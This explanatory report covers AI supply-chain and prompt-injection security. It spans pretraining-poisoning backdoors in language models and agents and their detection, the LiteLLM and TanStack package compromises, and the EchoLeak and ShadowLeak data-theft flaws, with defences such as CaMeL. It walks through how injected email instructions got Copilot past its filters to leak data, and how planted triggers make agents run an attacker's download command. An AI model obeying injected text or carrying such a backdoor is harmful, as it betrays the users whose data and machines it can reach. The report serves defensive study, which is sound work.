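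After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might erase a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this only in part, and say they did not assess realistic further training. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They also simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write examples against it.

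Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When an agent read the trigger, it was meant to download a program from the attacker's address and run it.

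One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. With this trigger, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle model on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. A prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

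Clean training after pretraining therefore can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. But the 0.1% in this experiment amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, so they did not test whether the necessary number of documents is constant. Their results suggest that a useful attack on an agent takes far more than 250 documents, at least in models this small.

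### What a hash can and cannot confirm

Suppose a publisher collects a dataset that happens to include 250 poisoned pages, then computes its hash and posts both. A company later downloads the dataset and computes the same hash. The match confirms that the company has an exact copy of the publisher's file, but that copy includes the poisoned pages. A hash depends only on the bytes in the file, so it doesn't show who wrote them or what a model will learn from them.

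The same is true of a checkpoint. If training has put a backdoor into the weights, the publisher computes the hash from those weights, and every faithful copy will match. A digital signature doesn't help either if the signer doesn't know about the backdoor. The Australian government and seven foreign agencies, including New Zealand's NCSC, warn in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2025) that these checks do not cover changes made before publication.

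Hashes catch later changes, including those made in the attack on lists of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues supplied integrity checks for the most popular program that downloads such datasets. To counter frontrunning, they proposed copying pages in random order, or waiting before including new text so that moderators have time to revert it. Waiting doesn't help with a site the attacker owns, because nobody else can revert changes there.

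With a full provenance record for a dataset, a developer could find and remove everything that came from a malicious site once someone had exposed it, though the record alone would not identify the poison. The Australian guidance describes such tracking as still in development. According to a Cisco report quoted in IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated*, most model repositories give no cryptographic assurance of who trained a model or what data influenced it. Dataset entries in an SBOM could supply some of that information.

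### Quarantine and filtering

The guidance also recommends keeping outside data on isolated machines, scanning it automatically and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. Isolation protects against files that attack the computer, such as the malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. Poisoned text does nothing until a model trains on it, so of these measures only the scan could catch it.

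An imperfect filter can still help. If it catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000. False alarms also do less harm here than in scanning model files, because a developer with a web-sized collection can discard some good pages without having anyone check them.

Hu and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that poison written as ordinary prose gives it little to detect. The 99% in the example also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. If the poisoned documents all share a style that the filter misses, they all get through. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that never appears in the training data, so a filter that searches the data for that behaviour would find nothing. They did this to give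 a dataset's owner a way to detect whether a model had trained on the dataset, and they report that less than 0.005% of the tokens were enough.

The guidance also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. A model trained without the poisoned documents should not react to the trigger. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, and the models would differ noticeably only on prompts that contain it. Pretraining several large models is also very expensive.

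### Searching the finished model

A company that downloads a model often has no access to its training data, and ordinary tests of the model don't reveal poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research on a scanner for models with public weights. The underlying paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), builds on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. TechRadar's *As adoption grows confidence in safeguards must rise with it* lists other warning signs, including output that becomes less random after the trigger. Particle News' *Microsoft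 releases scanner to detect backdoored open weight LLMs* reports few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The gibberish backdoor could be hard for this scanner to detect because it makes the output more random.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights without running the model. On two small models, the method ranked a token from the true trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar let the attacker adapt to the method, it found the trigger in none of 16 models. In half of those models, the attacker used random noise to mislead the method, and the backdoors still worked every time.

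Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that several detectors scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the model had learned that trigger from 4,096 examples, and the detectors that read internal states had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

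An engineer who finds a backdoor this way may still be unable to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines harmless backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning many of them off rarely stopped the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason such behaviour is hard to detect before it happens. In Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a trigger during pretraining, the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers separately from the model's usual representation of language. Tools that read the language from the model's internal state still detect English well into the later layers.

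In these tests, the researchers knew which models or prompts had a backdoor, so they could count how many a detector missed. A company scanning a downloaded model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, so it can't tell how much a clean result lowers the risk.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider controlling an agent's actions more practical. Whatever the trigger, their agent had to run a download command to cause harm. Isolation, a list of permitted commands or a human approval step could stop that command even if nobody found the backdoor. These controls help much less when the text itself is harmful, for example when a model gives a customer false advice.

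## The LiteLLM package compromise of March 2026

Attackers can also reach a generative AI system through the ordinary software around the model. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a Python package that many companies use to connect their programs to language models. The group got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code.

### Why LiteLLM sits beside so many credentials

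Each model provider has its own format for requests, so a company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would normally maintain separate code for each. With LiteLLM, the company's programs send every request in OpenAI's format, and the package translates it for the chosen provider. The package's maintainer, a company also called LiteLLM, lists more than 100 supported models in its documentation. Developers can call LiteLLM from a program or run it as a *proxy*, a server that handles model requests for a whole organisation.

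To do this, LiteLLM needs the company's key for every provider. Developers often supply the keys as *environment variables*, named values that a program receives when it starts and that any code inside the program can read. The same machine may also hold passwords for databases and cloud services. Williams (2026) points out in *The LiteLLM Backdoor Shows Why AI Gateways Are Prime Supply-Chain Targets* that secrets naturally accumulate in LiteLLM as a result. Malicious code in LiteLLM can find the keys for every provider, rather than the one key it might find in a package for a single provider.

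### From a scanner to the package registry

Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes and automated jobs can respond to the proposals. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that one of Trivy's jobs ran code from these proposals with access to the project's secrets, so an outsider could propose a change containing code that stole them. Akamai (2026) reports that TeamPCP attacked Trivy on 19 March using a token stolen this way about three weeks earlier.

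The group published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's automated jobs. A project that specified an old version by its label could then receive malicious code.

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish each new version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses in the pipeline. The pipeline, which ran on the CircleCI service, didn't specify an exact version of Trivy. All its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, including one for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from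 which Python's installers download packages. Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious version of Trivy ran during a scan and read the credentials from the environment variables.

Accounts of this step differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the investigation, says someone may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. An analysis by the security company Snyk, reposted as Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), blames the Trivy add-on for GitHub, which would not explain a theft from CircleCI. Dholakia and Jaff call their version their present understanding and had asked Google's security firm Mandiant to confirm the source. The accounts agree that the compromise traces back to Trivy, but exactly how is less certain.

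According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The group uploaded both directly to the registry, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline, and left the source code on GitHub untouched, so reviewing that code would have revealed nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) stresses that a package can differ from the source code it supposedly comes from.

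### What the malicious versions did

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. 1.82.8 also installed a startup file, which made the code run whenever Python started on the machine, even in a program that never used LiteLLM.

The code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted them and sent them to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware also collected cryptocurrency wallets, tried to spread through Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), and installed a backdoor that could fetch more code later. Removing LiteLLM would therefore not have been enough. Datadog advised companies to treat every credential on an affected machine as exposed and to look for signs of further intrusion.

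A bug in the malware helped reveal the attack. The startup file in version 1.82.8 caused Python processes to multiply until the machine crashed. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack after a crash inside Cursor, a code editor. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it.

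### How many organisations it reached

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. That would put their removal at about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon discovered the attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and puts the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload. This timeline fits the time of discovery much better, and PyPI carried out the quarantine itself. Snyk estimates about three hours, and Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says at least two hours.

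Sonatype puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at three million downloads a day, and Snyk puts it at 3.4 million. PyPI estimates 15 to 20 million installations a week, or 2.1 to 2.9 million a day. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and used this figure to estimate that 40% to 50% of users accept whatever version is newest. At about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI would expect roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that.

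Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because a build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while one download may end up on many servers. Later estimates used the stolen data instead. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated the number of victims at nearly 2,500 organisations.

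The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) adds a figure of 434,000 software pipelines, but this figure appears in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated. The best available estimate of exposed organisations is about 2,500. Attackers did not necessarily break into all of them, since a company that replaced its credentials quickly may have suffered little. But companies had little time to do this, because the security company Wiz, cited by Williams, saw attackers testing stolen secrets within as little as 24 hours.

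### Which defences would have broken the chain

A security scanner needs access to code but not to the credential used to publish a package. LiteLLM has since begun splitting its pipeline into four isolated environments, one each for two kinds of tests, security scans and publishing. If the pipeline had been split this way in March, the malicious version of Trivy would still have run, but without access to the publishing credential. The same principle would have protected Trivy, whose job on GitHub gave strangers' code access to secrets. Separation is probably the most valuable defence against this chain of attacks because it works even if nobody recognises the malicious code. However, it can't protect the publishing step from malicious code in that step's own tools.

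*Pinning* a dependency, which means fixing it to an exact version, could have stopped the attack at two points. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a version from before 19 March, its pipeline would not have picked up the new malicious release. Users who had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 or earlier didn't receive the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container for running the proxy, had pinned its dependencies, and LiteLLM says this kept the image's users from being affected.

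Pinning a version number alone is weak protection if an attacker can change what it refers to, as TeamPCP did with the labels of trivy-action. PyPI therefore recommends recording hashes as well, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. The usual tool is a *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application needs. It has to include transitive dependencies, because some victims never chose LiteLLM and got it through an agent framework or an MCP server. A lock file can also lock in malware if it is created while a malicious version is available, as one was at noon on 24 March.

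TeamPCP could steal LiteLLM's publishing credential and use it later because PyPI's ordinary tokens are long-lived. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved automated workflow a short-lived token for publishing releases. This would probably have prevented the uploads, since a token copied during a scan would have expired before the group used it. LiteLLM later adopted Trusted Publishers, as did Telnyx, a telephone-services package that TeamPCP compromised three days after LiteLLM. The method protects much less if malicious code runs inside the approved workflow, where it can use a new token immediately.

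Trusted Publishers can also supply provenance records for releases from the approved workflow. The malicious versions of LiteLLM did not come from that workflow. If LiteLLM's releases had normally carried these records and users' installers had refused any release without one, the installers would have blocked the malicious versions even after they reached the registry. The records alone would not have protected users whose installers didn't check for them.

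The last defence is a *dependency cooldown*, PyPI's term for having an installer refuse any version younger than, say, three days. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours and those of Telnyx for 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a three-day delay would have kept both off the user's machine. It might also have kept the malicious Trivy release out of LiteLLM's pipeline, if someone had withdrawn that release before the delay ended. The changed labels are harder to guard against this way, because a version with an old number can look old enough to install.

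Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits to install new versions, because security companies scan new packages without using them. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because it had crashed a machine, but Sonatype says its software blocked the malicious versions within seconds. Waiting is risky when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a scanner that identifies urgent security updates, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, let such updates through by default. An attacker might try to disguise a malicious release as an urgent security update.

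### The worm of May 2026

In TeamPCP's campaign, malware in one package stole other developers' credentials, which the group then used to compromise their packages. A *worm* automates this kind of spread. On 11 May, researchers at the security company Aikido discovered a worm that became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the attack reports malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and of two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the official package of the French AI developer Mistral.

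LiteLLM escaped this time because it had never installed Mistral's package. It sends requests directly to Mistral's service through the same general-purpose web library it uses for other providers. Leaving out a package fully protects an AI stack from that package, but thousands of others remain. After the March attack, Nvidia's Jim Fan had recommended small, purpose-built programs over long chains of dependencies. This approach reduces the risk from other people's code but leaves developers with more of their own to maintain.

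The npm packages included 42 from TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that malicious code took over the machine that was building a TanStack release, and TanStack's own pipeline then published the packages. The attacker therefore did not have to steal a long-lived npm password. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* that the worm hijacked the short-lived tokens that GitHub's automated jobs use to prove their identity.

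Their short lifetime gave little protection, because the malicious code was already running inside the release job. The worm may also have defeated provenance checks. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* cites reports that the worm could create valid provenance records at Level 3 of SLSA, a public standard for how well a build process resists tampering. Such a record would correctly name TanStack's pipeline as the source without revealing that someone else controlled the pipeline at the time.

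The worm also reached OpenAI. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, OpenAI says the malware affected two employee devices. It says it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Sharma reports that a limited amount of credential material was taken from some of OpenAI's internal code repositories.

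OpenAI ended login sessions and replaced credentials, along with the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. It asked Mac users to update their applications by 12 June. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*, Windows and iOS users didn't have to do anything. Replacing the certificates was a sensible precaution, because anyone who could sign as OpenAI could pass off malware as its software. OpenAI itself found that nothing worse happened, and customers can do little to check that finding. Sharma asks what evidence companies in the EU should keep when a supplier has an incident like this.

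### LiteLLM again in October

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's pipeline published another malicious version, 1.107.0. By then LiteLLM had adopted several defences it lacked in March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists Trusted Publishers, signed container images, version labels that nobody could change, and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed the publishing rule so that two engineers could deliver daily bug fixes.

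Early reports, including Help Net Security's, traced the attack to login tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. LiteLLM (2026) later warned that some of its first statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and published a fuller analysis on 23 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises that analysis. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM had put a file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public repository. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled that one.

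On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, although it only needed permission to propose code changes. With the owner's access, the attacker ran automated jobs that stole the tokens of two more engineers. The attacker then used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. A rule that two people must approve a release cannot stop an attacker who holds both people's tokens.

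Both failures in this account concern access. If the token could only have proposed changes, the leaked key would have been far less useful, and cancelling the key in May would have stopped the attack at its first step. The signature on the release was genuine, so it gave no warning. However, the build record named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but software that compared the record with the expected name would have caught it.

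LiteLLM said the malicious package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. This time the attack also reached the official container images, which had been safe in March. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It searched for cloud credentials and the login files of the coding assistants Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and it tried to read the provider keys stored in the LiteLLM proxy's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz connected this to *LLMjacking*, in which criminals run models at the victim's expense.

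Pinning an earlier version or delaying updates by three days would have protected LiteLLM's users in October as well as in March. Earlier versions were safe, and the malicious version was available for far less than three days. Neither measure depended on how well LiteLLM protected its keys.

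## EchoLeak and prompt injection in a workplace assistant

An attacker can steal data through a company's AI assistant without tampering with its model or software. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed *EchoLeak*, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee then asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot could follow those instructions and leak private data. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

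### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Parameterised queries protect a database because the engine fixes what a command does before it reads the user's text. If someone uses a search box to enter a command that would delete all suppliers, the engine looks for a supplier with that name and finds none. A prompt has no such protection, because instructions and documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens. A label such as "the following text is an email" is also part of that sequence. Training can teach a model to follow such labels, but no separate component enforces them.

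David C suggests treating prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a program into using access they don't have themselves. The sender of an email can't open the recipient's files, but may be able to trick the recipient's assistant into doing so. Developers can fix this weakness in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few developers had protected them.

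### How EchoLeak worked

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, disguised as ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, its search placed the email in the prompt next to internal documents, and the model followed the instructions. It added an image to its answer and put private information from those documents in the image's web address. The employee's program automatically requested the image from that address, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have noticed a broken image at most.

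Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved addresses. The classifier didn't flag the email as an attack, and the filter missed one way of writing links. The approved addresses included a Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites, and that service passed the request on to the attacker. File permissions didn't help, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read.

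Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer and told Fortune (2025) that Aim had reported the problem before it affected anyone. Microsoft was in the best position to look for attacks because it ran the service, but outsiders can't easily check its finding.

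Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft from an AI product in use. Researchers demonstrated the theft, but nobody is known to have carried it out against a customer. Similar demonstrations already existed. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

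### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Copilot met all three because it could read the employee's files, any outsider could send it text by email, and the image address carried data to the attacker.

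Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An assistant that only summarises public web pages has nothing private to steal. If an assistant reads only text the company controls, an outsider has nowhere to put the instructions. If the assistant can't send data outside the company, an injected instruction might still make the model collect confidential figures and put them in its answer. Only the employee would see that answer.

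The ability to send data out is often the easiest of the three to remove. Willison lists 14 earlier flaws of this kind, starting with one in ChatGPT in April 2023, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by closing the route the data took. But there are many possible routes, because a tool that can load an image, call an outside service or show the user a link can send data out. In *ShadowLeak*, another flaw from 2025, a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent visit an attacker's web address that contained data from the user's Gmail inbox. The request came from the research service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June, and a fix followed in early August.

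Users can also create the three conditions by connecting tools from different makers. One tool may read private files while another fetches web pages, and neither maker can fix the combination. A single MCP server can also meet all three conditions. Willison notes that GitHub's official server could read public issues that anyone can write, open private code, and propose changes in a way that exposed it. Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions.

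Willison's three conditions apply only to data theft. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes other things an attacker might want an email assistant to do, such as delete an important message or ask a colleague to approve something that weakens security. Neither attack needs to send data outside the company.

### Training and filters

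AI developers train models to resist injected instructions, and the best models now resist most attacks in published tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker targeting Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

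The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Opus 5 as a browser agent. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. At the 0.2% success rate in Gray Swan's test, an attacker could expect about two successes in 1,000 attempts.

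On an older benchmark, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with 100 would have been about 99%, so some of the tested situations were probably much harder to attack than others. These rates can't be compared with those for Opus 5 because the benchmarks differ.

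Developers are also difficult to compare using their own reports. VentureBeat examined safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested four kinds of use, some with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. The July comparison uses an outside company's test, but Anthropic chose to publish it, and it favoured Anthropic's model.

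Companies can add a filter that checks text before the model reads it, as Microsoft did. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers who adapted to a defence got past many filters that had stopped a fixed set of attacks. Filters also remove useful text. In the same tests, with two of the strictest filters, the model completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks.

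Lower success rates still help because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason. But a low average rate is not enough when anyone who emails a company could reach its confidential files. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### CaMeL on one email task

Another kind of defence limits what injected text can change, on the assumption that it will sometimes deceive the model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced the best-known example, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it using a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

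CaMeL uses two models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but never the email. It turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
address = extract("Bob's address", message)
send(to=address, text="We meet tomorrow.")
```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs the lines one at a time:

1. It fetches the latest email and labels it as untrusted.
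2. It gives the email to the *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return an email address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter labels it as untrusted too.
3. Before sending the reminder, it checks a rule that the company or user has set, such as "send mail only to known addresses". If the address is known, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL asks the user for approval.

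Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the instruction, so the program has no line that forwards anything. The quarantined model reads it but has no tool for sending mail. At most, the attacker can make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's.

Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but without labels or rules, so his version would have sent the reminder to the stranger. CaMeL catches the substitution by tracking where the address came from, without needing to recognise the attack.

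The rules are also CaMeL's main burden. Someone has to write and update them, and users who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, an experienced security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Fixing the steps in advance would not have been enough to stop EchoLeak. Copilot searched and answered as the employee had asked, and the malicious email changed only the content of the answer. A system like CaMeL would also have needed a rule that treats loading an image as sending data and blocks it if the image's address contains private information.

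### What the protection costs

Other research teams have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, chat and travel, and with attacks hidden in the data. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present. The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini and also reports no successful attacks, but the number of completed tasks fell by more than half. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models.

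The first two papers propose rival designs, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own tests, so their results may understate what CaMeL can do. One of CaMeL's creators also co-wrote a newer evaluation, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at planning, though it remains considerable.

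Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds that it needs another, it can fetch that one too. CaMeL can do this only if the program already provides for it. The privileged model also needs a description in advance of how each tool arranges its results, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added this to the tool descriptions.

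Some requests leave an agent almost nothing to plan. Ma and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Anyone who can edit the list can then choose the agent's actions, and no defence can determine from the request alone which actions the user wants.

### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and had a coordinator delegate parts of the user's request to them. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, but 0.2% did when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. They used CaMeL without any rules about recipients or private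 data, so the improvement came from keeping the plan separate from the data.

All the remaining successful attacks exploited the way one agent passes text to another. In a separate demonstration, the user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction. The coordinator included the resulting summary in a request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent Julie the summary and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

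To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed *multi-CaMeL*, which gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The privileged model receives only the instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. None of the 949 attacks then succeeded against any model, and performance on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

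In Multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which of the steps already in the plan are run. For example, if a program sends one of two replies depending on an email's content, the email's sender can decide which reply goes out. The interpreter can also fail to track a value that depends on untrusted data only through such a choice, and might then wrongly allow that value into an instruction.

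### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

A company that needs an assistant for only a few jobs can often use a simpler design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must never be able to trigger a harmful action. In the strictest one, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. This suits a customer-service chatbot that shows people a link to their last order or their password settings, but it is too limited for most email tasks.

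Each of the more flexible options for an email assistant leaves a gap. Employees can review every message before it goes out, but they may miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. A fixed plan stops an incoming email from adding steps, but the email can still influence the wording of a reply. If a quarantined model writes the reply, an attacker may be able to plant a new injection in it that targets the receiving colleague's assistant.

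The company that wants a list of supplier contracts expiring this quarter could avoid most of these problems. A separate model without tools could read each contract and return only an expiry date. Ordinary code could then compare the dates and email the matching file numbers to the purchasing department. A hidden instruction in one contract could falsify only that contract's date. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly note that a malicious file could trick an invoice-collecting agent into counting it as an invoice, but the attacker could achieve the same thing by submitting a real one.

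## Third-party tools and skills for AI agents

An AI agent acts through tools, which third parties often write. An MCP server might let the agent send email or search a database. A *skill* is a file of instructions that an agent can load for a relevant task, such as a guide to preparing a monthly sales report. Both become part of the agent's supply chain, as LiteLLM does when a company installs it, but they also add text that the model reads and may follow.

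SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* reports that the number of public MCP servers grew from about 100, when Anthropic released the standard in November 2024, to more than 10,000 active ones by the end of 2025. It also cites an early 2026 census that listed 17,468. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* estimates only about 9,400 for mid-2026, so the total is uncertain.

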